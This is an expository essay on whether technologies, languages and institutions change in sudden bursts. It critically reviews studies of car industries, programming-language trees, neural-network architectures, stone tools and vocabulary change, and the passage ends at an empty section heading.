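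Evidence from other industries also counts against a single trigger for shakeouts. Klepper and Simons studied cars, tyres, televisions and penicillin in *Technological Extinctions of Industrial Firms* (1997), and concluded that neither dominant designs nor particular inventions set off the shakeouts. Early firms gradually became dominant, partly through innovation. The cause of the tyre industry's shakeout in the 1920s remains disputed, because *The Life-Cycle of a Competitive Industry* attributes it to one invention, the Banbury mixer of 1916.

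A product's surprise success could also drive out competitors before the industry agrees on a design. Argyres, Bigelow and Nickerson, in *Dominant designs, innovation shocks, and the follower's dilemma*, argue that more firms often leave an industry long before a dominant design emerges, after a product meets unexpectedly high demand and forces other firms to reposition themselves. The Model T is an obvious candidate for such a product. It could have ruined other makers by outselling them, whether or not anyone copied its layout.

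### Distant leaps and small refinements

In the 1990s the theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman offered an explanation that involves neither firms nor customers. He placed designs on a fitness landscape, where height represents performance. When the parts of a design affect one another, the landscape is rugged, with many separate peaks. Designs that differ in one part usually perform about equally well, but changing many parts at once is almost like picking a new design at random.

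A simple calculation shows why this favors leaps early on. Suppose performance across the landscape follows a bell curve, and a slightly altered design's performance has a correlation of 0.95 with the original's. The gains below are in standard deviations, and a failed attempt counts as a gain of zero.

| Current design | Chance that a leap improves it | Average gain from a leap | Chance that a small change improves it | Average gain from a small change |
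|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 0.40 | 50% | 0.12 |
| 1 above average | 16% | 0.08 | 44% | 0.10 |
| 2 above average | 2.3% | 0.008 | 37% | 0.08 |
| 3 above average | 0.1% | 0.0004 | 32% | 0.06 |

At first a leap gains three times as much as a small change, but once a design is two standard deviations above average, small changes gain about ten times as much as leaps. Kauffman applied this reasoning to both Cambrian animals and technology. Yin and Wang's model similarly combines radical and incremental search.

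The argument explains why big differences between designs appear early, but not why a whole industry would adopt the same design. Makers who refine different starting points should settle on different designs, much as European car makers did. Explaining the American outcome requires another factor, such as copying, economies of scale or buyers with similar tastes. Engineers also don't try distant designs at random, since they can use physics to judge which are more promising.

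### Gradual engineering and abrupt markets

In Levinthal's history of wireless, gradual engineering led to abrupt changes in markets. Heinrich Hertz built his equipment in the 1880s to test a theory of electromagnetism, and only needed to detect waves across a room. Guglielmo Marconi used similar equipment, with only small changes at first, to send telegraph signals. His customers, shipping companies and navies, needed range and had far more money to spend than a physics laboratory, so development sped up and took a different direction.

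Wireless telephony brought another change in requirements, because speech needs a continuous wave and the early telegraph transmitters sent separate bursts. Engineers eventually settled on vacuum-tube transmitters, which could also be used for radio broadcasting. Each new use was a kind of ecological opportunity, and the technology changed rapidly after entering it. A forecaster who looked only at the equipment at the time of entry would have had little reason to expect those changes.

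Sudden change can also happen within a single market if a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Loch and Huberman (1999), in *A Punctuated-Equilibrium Model of Technology Diffusion*, modelled an old and a new technology that both improve gradually. Users choose repeatedly between them, judge their performance imperfectly, and benefit when others make the same choice. The market then has two stable states, one where nearly everyone uses the old technology and one where nearly everyone uses the new one. It can stay in the old state for a long time and then switch abruptly.

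In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the old technology scores 100 and gains 1 point a year, while the new one starts at 80 and gains 3. Each also gets a bonus of up to 20 points in proportion to its share of users. If x is the new technology's share, a user will switch when

new score − old score > 20(1 − 2x)

The two scores are equal after 10 years. But when almost nobody uses the new technology, it needs a lead of 20 points to attract users, and it reaches that lead only after 20 years. The first users to switch then raise its share, which lowers the lead that everyone else requires, so the rest soon follow even though neither technology has suddenly improved.

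If misjudgements or a sales campaign had already brought the new technology a 25% share, it would need a lead of only 10 points, which it would reach in year 15. With a 60% share, it could win users while still 4 points behind. Loch and Huberman similarly found that users can adopt a new technology before or after it matches the old one's performance, depending on how strongly the system resists switching. Firms can try to influence the outcome. JVC, for example, licensed its VHS video format to many other manufacturers and beat Sony's Betamax, which had reached the market first.

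### Recognising a dominant design in time

Anderson and Tushman held that people can recognise a dominant design only in retrospect. This follows from their definition, which counts a design as dominant only after it has held more than half of new sales or installations for at least four years. Utterback and Suarez disagreed that hindsight was necessary. George White, whose work Utterback cites, listed several early signs in 1978. A promising design removes a basic technical limit without imposing a strict new one, makes improvements to other parts more valuable, opens new markets, and builds on existing operations.

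Nobody seems to have counted how often such early judgements were right. A fair test would have to score competing designs before the outcome was known, including those that later failed, because almost any sign can look reliable when only the winners are examined. Until then, there can be no reliable figure for how often recognition comes only afterwards.

Even a correct judgement that a design is dominant may soon be out of date. Murmann and Frenken's review includes research that found a dominant design in aircraft only from 1933 to 1942 and in motorcycles only from 1937 to 1949, after which variety grew again as people found more uses for both. An analyst who applied the four-year rule to aircraft from 1933 could not have confirmed the design's dominance until 1937, about five years before it ended.

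## Family trees of programming languages and neural networks

The ancestry of programming languages is easier to trace than that of cars. Lists of cars show how many makes and models existed, but seldom which design came from which. The first programming languages date from the 1950s, and the designer of a new one usually combines parts of older ones. By tracing these links, researchers can check whether a burst of new languages descended from a common ancestor, which is the first requirement for a radiation.

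### A tree made from Wikipedia

The best-known attempt is Valverde and Solé's *Punctuated equilibrium in the large-scale evolution of programming languages* (2015). For 347 languages that appeared between 1952 and 2010, they used Wikipedia's lists of the earlier languages that had influenced each one. The lists form a tangled network because most designers borrow from several sources. To turn it into a tree, Valverde and Solé kept only each language's link to the parent they calculated to be most influential. Their calculation used a measure of similarity between languages, which they compare in *Modeling the Evolution of Programming Languages* to Amazon's recommendation algorithms. They put the horizontal exchanges among languages in a separate network.

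The tree of programming languages has two main families, imperative and functional. An imperative program is a sequence of steps, while a functional program is a set of functions that programmers can combine. Crafa (2015), in *Modelling the Evolution of Programming Languages*, notes that this division matches the known history. She also describes two radiations, or bursts of diversification, that Valverde and Solé found. The first came in the 1950s and 1960s with the birth of structured programming, which organises code into blocks and loops, and the second came in the 1980s with the personal computer. Valverde and Solé attribute the radiations to new technological and social niches, which designers filled with improved combinations of older components. They compare the continuing experimentation to the Cambrian explosion.

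The very unequal sizes of the two families are weak evidence of bursts. Holman compares the shapes of human language family trees with those expected if languages split and died out at constant rates. A similar baseline for programming languages might start with two founders and make every existing language equally likely to be the main parent of the next. With 347 languages, every possible pair of family sizes would then be equally likely, and one family would end up with at least 90% of the languages about a fifth of the time.

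Keeping only one parent per language can also make borrowed features look like new inventions. If a designer takes loops from one language and functions from another, but the tree keeps only the link to the first, the functions will look new. Valverde and Solé saw object-oriented programming, which organises a program around bundles of data and the operations on them, appear in many separate branches, and concluded that the branches had evolved toward it independently. Crafa thinks this conclusion is largely a product of using a tree. Designers could have copied the idea across branches, and the tree leaves out the links that would show this.

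### What set off the bursts

Structured programming is a doubtful cause of the first burst because it is a way of writing programs, and so partly describes the new languages themselves. The burst also falls at the start of the record, when the number of languages was bound to rise from zero because nobody had needed them before there were computers.

The personal computer is a better candidate for the second burst because it was a separate development that researchers can date, although the date depends on whether the opening came with its invention or its spread. Ellipse's *Punctuated evolution*, an article on later work by Valverde's group, notes that researchers at Xerox PARC had personal computers years before Apple sold them to the public. The group now argues that sudden cultural change can happen without an outside shock. People keep inventing during a quiet period, but most copy what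 others already use, so they can switch abruptly to something new, as in Loch and Huberman's model. If people copy too much, however, nothing new spreads.

This explanation concerns how much languages are used rather than the variety shown in the tree. *A Cultural Diffusion Model for the Rise and Fall of Programming Languages* (Valverde and Solé, 2015) also concerns use, modeling how languages compete and are abandoned. Wikipedia data don't cleanly separate use from variety, because a language that nobody adopted is less likely to have an article. A period when programmers were unusually willing to try new languages could therefore look like a period when designers invented more of them.

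A different list shows no bursts. *On the Evolution of Programming Languages* (2020) reports a stable rate of about 11 new languages a decade over sixty years. That makes about 66 languages, less than a fifth of Valverde and Solé's sample, and a list of notable languages may hide bursts if the person compiling it picks a few from every period. The counts are also too small to rule out moderate bursts. Chance alone would give a standard deviation of about 3.3 around the average of 11, so a decade with 50% more languages than average would not stand out.

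Neither list settles the question, and *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* goes too far when it cites programming languages as one of several cases showing that punctuated change is characteristic of technology. A better test would check whether the 1980s burst still appears in a list that includes failed languages. Such lists are hard to complete. Exploring Data's *Visualizing Influence Relations of Programming Languages*, which maps influences from a database based largely on Wikipedia, warns that the data may be wrong or incomplete.

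### Removing parts from neural networks

An architecture is the arrangement of parts in a neural network, such as its layers and the connections between them. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026), an April preprint, claims that architectures follow the same statistical laws as living things. The evidence includes 935 ablation experiments from 161 papers.

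In an ablation, researchers remove or change one part of a system, keep everything else the same and measure how much performance changes. Spiro expresses the result as a share of the original score:

Δ = (score after the change − original score)/|original score|

If a network classifies 80% of images correctly, and 76% after researchers remove one layer, Δ is −0.05. Spiro treats Δ like the effect of a mutation on an organism's reproductive success. Biologists call the spread of such effects across many mutations the *distribution of fitness effects*. It shows how many mutations are harmful, neutral or helpful, and how large the effects are.

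Removing a whole component was harmful in 68% of the 568 experiments that tried it, neutral in 19% and helpful in 13%. Spiro compared the distribution of effects, which was heavy-tailed, with data for eight organisms, from viruses to humans, in which at most 5% of mutations were helpful. He attributes the higher share of helpful changes in AI to the foresight of engineers, who test changes they already think might work.

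But the share of helpful changes depends heavily on how the data were collected. Spiro gathered 140 experiments by hand and used Claude Sonnet, a language model, to extract another 795 from papers. None of the hand-collected changes was helpful, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ones. He explains that the hand-collected set contained only removals, while the model also found substitutions that improved performance. This can't explain why 13% of removals alone were helpful. If none of the 140 hand-collected removals was helpful, about 17% of the 428 extracted removals must have been. Extraction errors are one possible cause. For a measure where lower is better, such as an error rate, someone has to reverse the sign of Δ, and a missed reversal would make a harmful removal look helpful.

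The match with biology is also less direct than it looks. Spiro had data on the effects of individual mutations for only two of the eight cases, a virus and a gene from the bacterium *E. coli*. For the others, he generated artificial samples from published summaries. The two closest matches in shape, fruit flies and yeast, both use these artificial samples. Spiro acknowledges this and rests his main conclusions on the published proportions and on β, a number that describes the shape of the distribution of harmful effects. For AI, β is 0.65, compared with about 0.4 for fruit flies, 0.3 for mice and 0.2 for humans. He places 0.65 within a biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, but it is slightly above it.

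Even a perfect match might have little to do with evolution. Engineers keep the parts that help, so removing one from any well-made machine will usually do harm. Spiro considers this objection, using the example of removing parts from a Boeing 737, and notes that small random changes to ordinary software also have mostly harmful, heavy-tailed effects. He replies that three further patterns are specific to evolution.

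- Larger changes do more harm. In fact, replacing a component with a simpler one was harmful in 72% of cases, more often than removing it completely. Only small adjustments, at 51%, fit the order he describes.
- Different groups invented the same features independently. Spiro lists 14 features with three to five inventions each, including attention, which lets a network weigh some parts of its input more heavily than others. But he acknowledges that researchers read one another's work, so these counts are upper limits.
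- New architectures appeared in bursts and are now approaching a ceiling.

Only the last of these concerns radiation, since ablations describe finished designs and contain no information about when new ones appeared.

### Did 125 architectures arrive in bursts?

Spiro lists 125 named architectures from 2012 to 2024. The yearly number peaked at 16 in 2017, the year of the Transformer, the basis of most current language models. It peaked again at 19 in 2021. Spiro links the second peak to CLIP, which connects images with text, and to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

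He measures the unevenness of these counts by their coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. It is 0.53 for architectures, 0.79 for Cambrian trilobites and 2.19 for mammals around the time the dinosaurs died out, so by this measure architectures arrived more evenly than either group of animals. He mistakenly says that the value for architectures falls between the other two.

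Some of that unevenness would occur by chance. The average is 125/13, or about 9.6 architectures a year. If they arrived at random at a constant rate, the variance would equal the average, and the coefficient would be

√9.6/9.6 ≈ 0.32

A constant rate would produce a value as high as 0.53 only about once in a thousand tries, so the rate probably changed, though not necessarily in bursts. A steady rise in the expected number from 3 in 2012 to 16 in 2024, with ordinary random scatter, would also give a coefficient of about 0.53. The coefficient doesn't depend on the order of the years, so it can't be used to distinguish a steady climb from quiet years interrupted by peaks.

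The fossil figures are not a fair comparison either. They come from 5,831 trilobite and 7,391 mammal records, so chance contributes much less to their coefficients than to the one for architectures. Without that contribution, the architecture coefficient falls to about 0.42. Spiro's mammal data also run from 80 to 40 million years ago, including 14 million years before the meteorite struck. That quiet period before the burst makes the whole series look more uneven.

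Spiro also rescales the three histories so that they peak at the same time and height, then smooths them. The resulting curves look alike, but almost any series that rises and later falls would look similar after the same steps.

Spiro's evidence for a ceiling is a logistic curve fitted to the cumulative total of architectures. The fit has an R² of 0.994, where 1 would be perfect, and the curve levels off at about 142 architectures. Spiro concludes that architectural diversity has reached 88% of its capacity. But if the same number of architectures had appeared every year, with no limit, the cumulative total would be a straight line from 9.6 to 125. A logistic curve fitted to that line also has an R² of 0.994, and its ceiling is about 143. Real arrivals were less regular, but a fit this good would appear whether or not a limit existed.

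Spiro's curve puts a ceiling on a cumulative total, which is odd. In ecology, a habitat limits how many species can live there at one time, but the number that have ever lived there can keep growing. The curve implies that researchers will only ever name about 17 more architectures. The count may also be less complete for recent years, because new designs take time to become well known. Yunits (2017) saw a similar slowdown at the end of his count of programming languages and attributed it to missing data.

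Spiro predicts that any future bursts will be smaller than those of 2017 and 2021. Later counts can test this if they use the same rules for what to include. Showing a radiation would also require counting descendants. His catalogue records each architecture's parents, but the yearly totals combine image classifiers, language models and image generators, some of which came from different ancestors. Counting the Transformer's descendants would come closer to testing whether there was a radiation, especially if the count recorded how much they differed from one another.

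Researchers can also build trees from how models behave. *LLM DNA* (2025) measures how differently language models behave and uses a standard method from biology to arrange them in a tree by similarity. The tree was built without release dates, but it generally recovers the order in which models appeared from 2023 to 2025 and places Llama 3 near Llama 2. Its longer branches suggest that the Qwen and Gemma families changed faster than Llama. This is useful evidence about relatedness, but the method produces a tree from any set of distances. Models that two companies trained on similar text could end up on neighbouring branches even if neither company had copied the other.

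### Eras drawn in hindsight

Other writers divide the history of AI into periods without counting designs at all. Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence*, published in March, describe long periods of stasis separated by sudden transitions. They name five eras, mostly after geological ones:

| Era | Years | Event that ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Abiogenesis | 1943–1956 | Dartmouth Conference |
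| Symbolic | 1956–1986 | collapse of expert systems |
| Statistical | 1986–2012 | AlexNet's success at image recognition |
| Cenozoic | 2012–2017 | Transformer |
| Generative AI | 2017–present | none yet |

The events differ greatly in kind: a meeting, a commercial failure, a result and a design. Baciak and colleagues chose them in hindsight, and a historian could divide a steadily changing field this way by naming a famous event every decade or two. They also split the years since 2017 into four epochs, which leaves little time for long periods of stasis. They cite a speed-up in AI benchmark scores around April 2024 as independent support, but this is a change in growth rate and falls between the epoch boundaries they set at November 2022 and September 2024.

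They do propose a formal test for a transition, based on how use is divided among AI systems in different settings. If pᵢ is the share of one combination of system and setting, the entropy is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy, H, is low when one combination dominates and high when use is evenly spread. A transition occurs when H rises faster than a critical rate, dH/dt > λ. For example, suppose that in one setting three systems have 90%, 5% and 5% of use, so H is 0.39. If their shares become equal within a month, H rises to 1.10, which would count as a transition for any λ below 0.71 a month.

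But the test would miss some of the most important changes. If four systems with equal shares give way to one with 85% and three with 5% each, H falls from 1.39 to 0.59. The test detects only rises in H, so it would miss a new dominant design that took over in this way. And if a leader with 90% changes places with a rival that had 5%, H is the same before and after, so surveys taken only before and after the change would show no difference in H.

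Baciak and colleagues leave calibration to future work. They give no value for λ and measure no entropies, yet they write that the launch of ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek's release of a cheap Chinese model in January 2025 both far exceeded the threshold. They also suggest using the test to give early warning of transitions, which would require fixing λ in advance and counting false alarms as well as successes.

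### Foresight, borrowing and revival

Technological descent differs from biological descent in several ways that limit what any of these trees can show. One difference is that mutations happen whether or not they help, while the designer of a programming language chooses features for a purpose, and theorists often test those features first in small experimental languages. Crafa adds that the same people may both design a language and influence whether it succeeds. Objective-C, designed in the 1980s, became mainstream only when Apple required it for apps on its mobile devices, and in 2014 Apple released Swift to replace it. Apple's requirement resembled an ecological opportunity in biology, except that a single company created it and could plan when to end it.

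The best designs don't always win, even with foresight. *The Next 7000 Programming Languages* compares the languages people used in 2017 with those that might have evolved if the languages of the 1960s had adapted perfectly to programmers' needs, and finds three large mismatches. Crafa gives the example of Cobol, which is obsolete but still used in much financial software because rewriting working programs would risk introducing errors. This kind of stasis occurs when change is risky or expensive. Ford's specialised machinery, for example, made the Model T expensive to replace.

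Programming languages also lack the variation within a species on which natural selection acts. A computer will reject a Java program if its grammar is even slightly altered, so a language changes only when someone issues a new specification. Programs written in Java can't diverge as the isolated populations in Eldredge and Gould's theory do. A history of programming languages may therefore show a punctuated pattern, but it can't support their explanation for that pattern.

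Borrowing is a more serious problem for the trees, although it doesn't make them useless. Methods from biology work well when people copy something with occasional errors, as scribes did with manuscripts. Howe and Windram (2011), who give this example in *Phylomemetics*, note that a network can describe some histories better when material passes between branches. Greenhill, Currie and Gray simulated borrowing between human languages and found that realistic amounts hardly affected the shape of the reconstructed trees, though the estimated dates of splits tended to be too recent. Programming languages have known release dates, so these don't need to be estimated. But their designers borrow deliberately and often, so the finding about shape may not apply to them.

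Finally, unlike an extinct species, an abandoned design can return, because people can still read a description of it. Functional programming remained mostly outside mainstream languages for about fifty years, until C++ and Java added some of its central features in C++11 and Java 8. Crafa argues that this happened because efficient hardware now depends on many processors working at once, and functions that programmers can pass around and combine are well suited to dividing up the work. Neural networks have had a similar revival. Baciak and colleagues trace them to the 1940s, place the revival of a key training method in the era that began in 1986, and start another era with a neural network's success in 2012.

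A family tree that records only when each language appeared can make the revival of an old idea look like a burst of invention. Counting new functional languages would have given forecasters little warning that functional programming would enter the mainstream. The growing number of processors in ordinary computers was a better clue, since it showed that this old idea was about to become more useful.

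## Stone tools and languages

Programmers can use a surviving manual to revive an abandoned language. Before writing existed, a technique lasted only as long as someone was alive to teach it, so a community could lose it in a generation. Researchers can trace two products of this person-to-person learning, stone tools and vocabulary, over thousands of years.

### Steps in the stone-tool record

Archaeologists divide the Palaeolithic, the long period of chipped stone tools before farming, into three parts. Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2016), in *Game-Changing Innovations*, date the Lower Palaeolithic to about 3.3 million to 300,000 years ago, the Middle to 300,000 to 45,000, and the Upper to 50,000 to 10,000. Each part was much shorter than the one before, lasting about 3 million, 255,000 and 40,000 years. Toolmakers kept to similar basic methods within each part, so the changes between parts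 look sudden. Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the wider gaps in time between older finds.

The best-known step is the transition from the Middle to the Upper Palaeolithic, when long, narrow blades, bone tools and ornaments became common. *Paleolithic Punctuations and Equilibria* (Andersson, 2011) reviews findings that make it hard to treat this as a single event. People with modern skeletons lived at least 150,000 years before Upper Palaeolithic culture became widespread. Finds at Blombos Cave and Katanda in Africa suggest that some modern-looking behaviour began 100,000 years ago or earlier, then remained limited to a few places for tens of thousands of years. Neanderthals in Eurasia had cultures that archaeologists call transitional.

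The timing also depends on the measure. In 2024 Seiji Kadowaki and colleagues studied stone tools from southern Jordan to see how much cutting edge toolmakers got from a given amount of stone. The main increase came after the conventional boundary, when toolmakers began to produce very small blades.

The Middle Palaeolithic was not completely static either. Techniques appeared and disappeared in different regions without any long-term direction, but toolmakers preserved fine details of the core methods for more than 40,000 years.

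Many researchers attribute the steps to changes in the mind. Richard Klein, for example, suggested that human cognition improved about 50,000 years ago. On this view, people always used the best technology they could understand, so better tools are evidence of better brains. But as Andersson points out, nobody explains the gap between today's technology and that of a thousand years ago in this way. A change in climate could have started a burst by making old tools useless and new ones worthwhile. Larger populations could have had more inventors and teachers, but the evidence is mixed on whether population size predicts the number of tools. Some researchers argue that Tasmanians lost many of their tools after the island became isolated about 10,000 years ago, but others dispute this.

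### Rare inventions and the tools that follow them

Kolodny, Creanza and Feldman (2015), in *Evolution in leaps*, showed that steps can appear even if minds, climate and population size stay the same. In their model, each person has a very small chance of making a "lucky leap", an invention that doesn't depend on existing tools, such as the fishing net. Once people have nets, they have a reason to make weights to sink them, and they may adapt the idea to catch animals on land. Each leap makes between 1 and 20 such related tools possible, and people invent these far more readily than they make leaps.

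If each of a community's 100 people has a 1-in-10,000 chance of making a leap per generation, the community will average one leap every 100 generations. If a leap makes ten related tools possible and people work them all out within five generations, the community gains eleven tools in quick succession and then none for about 95 generations, until the next leap.

People can also combine a new invention with older tools, which makes later bursts larger. In one version of the model, leaps combine only with one another. In another, they also combine with existing combinations. If a fifth of all possible combinations are useful, a leap adds the following numbers of tools on average:

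| Leap | Related tools | Combinations with earlier leaps only | Combinations with earlier leaps and combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 10 | 1.8 | 4.2 |
| 20th | 10 | 3.8 | 31 |
| 50th | 10 | 9.8 | about 7,600 |

The explosive growth in the last column depends on people trying out and remembering all these combinations, which no small community could do.

Losses can be sudden too. A community is more likely to forget a tool if few people know how to make it. When it forgets a leap, it also loses the related tools and combinations that depend on it. For example, a community that loses the net weight can soon reinvent it, because people still have nets and need to sink them. If it loses the net, it must wait for another rare leap.

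The distribution of knowledge therefore matters as well as the number of people. In one simulation of 100 people, ten knew every tool and ninety knew only half of them. This community kept about as many tools as a community of fewer than 75 people who all had the same knowledge.

Environmental change causes a different pattern of loss, because people may abandon tools that are no longer useful, however many people can make them. Kolodny and colleagues suggest using this difference to identify the cause of a loss. If large losses occurred mainly in small populations, chance forgetting is the more likely cause, while similar losses in populations of every size would point to environmental change. In their simulations, the worst crashes followed rare environmental changes, because people had accumulated tools that worked in only one environment. When the environment changed often, people accumulated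 more tools that worked in several.

The model shows that steps can occur without an outside shock, but not that any particular step did. The steps disappear if people invent related tools so slowly that one burst runs into the next. A series can also look stepped over a few hundred generations and smooth over hundreds of thousands. Since the model can produce smooth or stepped curves, with linear or exponential growth, the shape of the stone-tool record alone can't confirm it.

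Archaeologists also see only part of the burst the model describes. Nets, hides and wooden tools usually rot, so the stone weights might be the only surviving evidence of a whole set of fishing tools. A more complete record could show more inventions in each burst, or fill the gaps between bursts and make the change look gradual.

### Inventions that change the pace

The 2015 model explains small steps better than the boundaries between the main parts of the Palaeolithic. In their 2016 extension, Kolodny and colleagues allowed a few leaps to change the conditions for later invention. A new way of getting food might let the population grow by 20% to 60%, and a better way of preserving knowledge, such as writing, might cut the rate of loss by 10% to 50%.

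These changes matter because the number of tools eventually settles at a level where inventions balance losses. A population of N people makes P·N leaps per generation, where P is each person's chance of making one. The chance of losing any given tool is K/N, where K sets the overall rate of loss, so the number of leaps that people still know settles at

N²·P/K

If the population grows by 40%, this number nearly doubles, because more people make more inventions and forget fewer of them. If the rate of loss falls by 30%, the number rises by 43%. The simulations therefore contain large, rare steps when conditions change and smaller, more frequent steps between them.

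In the 2015 example, stasis means that hardly anything new appears between leaps. It can also mean a balance between invention and loss, in which people keep inventing and forgetting tools but the total number stays about the same. The Middle Palaeolithic looks more like the second kind because techniques came and went, although the long survival of the core methods fits less well.

Large steps should also become harder to see as populations grow. In the extended model, food-related inventions of this kind arrive at the same average rate whatever the population size. But a population ten times as large forgets each tool a tenth as often, so the total number of tools takes about ten times as long to settle. As the population grows, eventually the next such invention will usually arrive before the effects of the last one have finished, and the steps will merge into a steady rise. Chance can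 also smooth out the steps. In two simulations with identical settings, one history was clearly stepped and the other was fairly smooth because its important inventions happened to come closer together. Researchers have only one human history, or at most a few regional ones, to compare with such simulations.

### Limits on what people could retain

Andersson argues that early technology was limited by how accurately people could pass it on, and that greater inventiveness would not have overcome this limit. He borrows the idea from work on the first genetic molecules, which copied themselves with many errors.

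Suppose a technique has L separate things to remember, and a learner gets each one right with probability q. The learner gets everything right with probability q^L. If correct knowledge spreads A times as well as faulty knowledge, it will survive only if A·q^L is at least 1. The longest technique that can last is therefore

L = ln A/(−ln q)

If A is 5 and learners get 99% of the items right, the limit is about 160 items. At 98% it falls to about 80, because doubling the error rate halves the limit. Correct knowledge would have to become five times more advantageous to double the limit, so better teaching would help techniques near the limit more than stronger competition would.

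Andersson then simulated a population in which every invention was an improvement and longer techniques were always more useful. The length of techniques still levelled off, and raising the rate of invention did not change the maximum. When he increased the accuracy of copying, techniques quickly grew to a new maximum, which produced a series of steps.

The model explains how intelligent people could have used similar tools for tens of thousands of years, but it does not explain why a step happened when it did, because Andersson raised the copying accuracy himself. Language, larger groups, specialised teachers and respect for tradition could all have improved accuracy. He thinks these must first have spread for other reasons, because better copying brings no technical benefit until someone has developed the more complex tools it makes possible.

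Andersson's model differs from that of Kolodny and colleagues on the effect of invention. Doubling each person's chance of a leap doubles the number of leaps people know in the Kolodny model, once losses balance gains, but does not change the ceiling in Andersson's. Testing this would require separate evidence of how often people invented things and how accurately they taught them, but the surviving tools reflect both.

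### Do languages change faster when they split?

Languages offer a more direct test, because linguists can compare lineages that split often with lineages that split rarely. In *Languages Evolve in Punctuational Bursts*, Atkinson, Meade and colleagues (2008) used family trees of Bantu, Indo-European and Austronesian languages, which together make up more than a third of the world's languages. The trees came from basic vocabulary, and the length of each branch measured how many words speakers had replaced.

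If vocabulary changes only with time, two living languages should be equally far from their common ancestor, however often their lineages split. But if each split adds a burst of change, the lineage with more splits should have changed more. Suppose speakers replace 40 words over a certain period, and each split adds two more replacements. A language with three splits would have 46 replacements, and one with ten would have 60. Bursts would account for 13% of the change in the first language and 33% in the second.

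In all three families, Atkinson and colleagues found more change along paths with more splits. They attributed 31% of the vocabulary differences among Bantu languages to bursts, 21% among Indo-European languages and 9.5% among Austronesian languages. Within the Austronesian family, the share was about 33% for Polynesian languages, whose speakers settled one Pacific island group after another. A few settlers may carry only some of a language's variants to a new place, and a new community may change its speech to set itself apart.

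The team uses Noah Webster's American dictionary as its example of a deliberate break. This example illustrates the team's result poorly, since British and American English still share almost all of their basic vocabulary.

The analysis had to correct for a distortion in the trees that can make lineages with many splits seem to change faster. If a word changes twice on a branch with no recorded splits, linguists may see only one change. More splits give them more points of comparison and a better chance of detecting both. *Abstract Profiles of Structural Stability Point to Universal Tendencies* used a simpler method for structural features of languages, such as grammar, and found an average correlation of 0.75 between splits and change. The paper suggests that bursts might explain about 50% of the change, but a correlation can't establish that share. If every lineage had 100 gradual changes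 plus one per split, the correlation would be perfect, yet bursts would account for less than 5% of the change in a language with five splits.

Borrowing is another possible source of error. English speakers took "they" and "egg" from Norse settlers centuries after English had separated from its continental relatives. Without dated texts, linguists could mistake such replacements for changes that happened when the languages split. Atkinson and colleagues say that borrowing can't account for their result. But a migrating community often leaves its old neighbours and meets new ones at about the same time, so it can be hard to separate the effects of splitting from those of contact.

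Later studies disagree about whether languages change in bursts when they split. *New Evidence from Linguistic Phylogenetics Identifies Limits to Punctuational Change* (Holman and Wichmann, 2016) reproduced the original result for branch lengths but found no bursts with an automated measure of difference and a much larger dataset. *Clocks with bursts* found that adding bursts at splits improved the fit in the original three families and in Sino-Tibetan.

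The kind of change that researchers measure may explain part of the disagreement. *Adapting the AIS for geographic and phylogenetic research on language change dynamics* found that, among languages descended from Latin, those with more splits in their history had replaced more words, but their sounds had not changed more. An automated comparison of word forms could combine the two kinds of change and hide a burst in vocabulary. The effect on words was also small, with each extra split associated with a loss of only about 0.14 percentage points of the Latin vocabulary.

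### Bursts at branching points in organisms and languages

Douglas, Bouckaert and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution is coupled with branching across many granularities of life*, built a model that estimates the family tree and the bursts together, and applied it to both organisms and languages. The amount of change on a branch is

μ·r·τ + s

where μ is the average rate of gradual change, r adjusts that rate for the branch, τ is the branch's length in time, and s is the sudden change from splits. The model also estimates how many splits are missing because one of the resulting lineages died out or is absent from the data. Douglas and colleagues compared this model with one that had only gradual change. In simulations with 500 characters, such as positions in a DNA sequence, their method identified the correct model in 150 of 200 cases and was undecided in the rest.

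They then studied three datasets in detail, and all three strongly favored bursts.

| Dataset | Characters | Average burst | Share of change at splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 161 Indo-European languages | 4,990 sets of related words | 0.12% of characters | 24% |
| 142 proteins that help cells read the genetic code | 494 positions | 8.8% | 27% |
| 79 living and fossil cephalopods, such as squid | 153 body features | 4.5% | 99% |

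However, the evidence favored bursts at splits in only five of eleven standard DNA datasets. It favored gradual change alone in three and was unclear in the other three.

The cephalopod figure's apparently strong support for Eldredge and Gould may be partly circular, since palaeontologists define extinct species by their form. The model also counts features that change together as separate changes, as when an animal loses its shell and every feature of that shell at once. It also assigned a large burst to the living nautilus, which has the same form as its fossil ancestor. Douglas and colleagues call this a false positive, caused by the many missing splits that the model placed on that branch.

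The Indo-European tree is also missing splits. It has 160 visible ones, and the model adds about 190 that left no language in the data. At the average burst size, these hidden splits would account for over a third of the sudden change. The estimate of their number assumes that languages split and died out at constant rates. If conquest or contact changed a language abruptly without splitting it, the model could wrongly attribute that change to a hidden split.

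Even if the estimates are right, vocabulary does not follow the punctuated pattern of Eldredge and Gould's theory, which requires stasis between splits. The average burst at an Indo-European split equals only about 125 years of ordinary change, and 76% of the change happened gradually between splits.

Tools and words can also change differently within the same group of peoples. *Contrasting modes of cultural evolution* studied speakers of the Kra-Dai languages, which include Thai and Lao, and found that their looms changed in bursts while their basic vocabulary changed gradually. People can replace one word without altering the others, but the parts of a loom must work together, so a change to one part may require or allow changes to several others.

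## Early states and government budgets

Political institutions, like machines, have parts that depend on one another. An army needs taxes, and officials who tax a large territory need to keep records. If a change in one part forces changes in the others, states may also develop in bursts. Researchers have looked for such bursts in the growth of states over thousands of years and in government spending from one year to the next.

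### Turning 51 traits into one score

The main source on early states is Seshat: Global History Databank, which began in 2009 and covers societies from the first farming villages to the eve of industrialisation. Its geographical unit is an area of about 100 by 100 kilometres, such as the Konya Plain in Turkey. For each century, the researchers identify the *polity* that controlled the area, which can be anything from a group of independent villages to an empire, and record the traits of that whole polity.

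The Seshat team reduced 51 of these traits to nine measures. Four describe size: the polity's population, its territory, the population of its largest city, and the number of levels in its hierarchies. The others cover government, infrastructure, writing, kinds of texts, and money. The team then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the nine measures that varies most from case to case. This sum is the complexity score. It accounts for 77% of the variation in the measures, and its correlations with them range from 0.80 (for money) to 0.93 (for population), so it is close to a plain average. The percentage is high partly because the team picked traits that it expected to rise together.

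### Stasis and clusters

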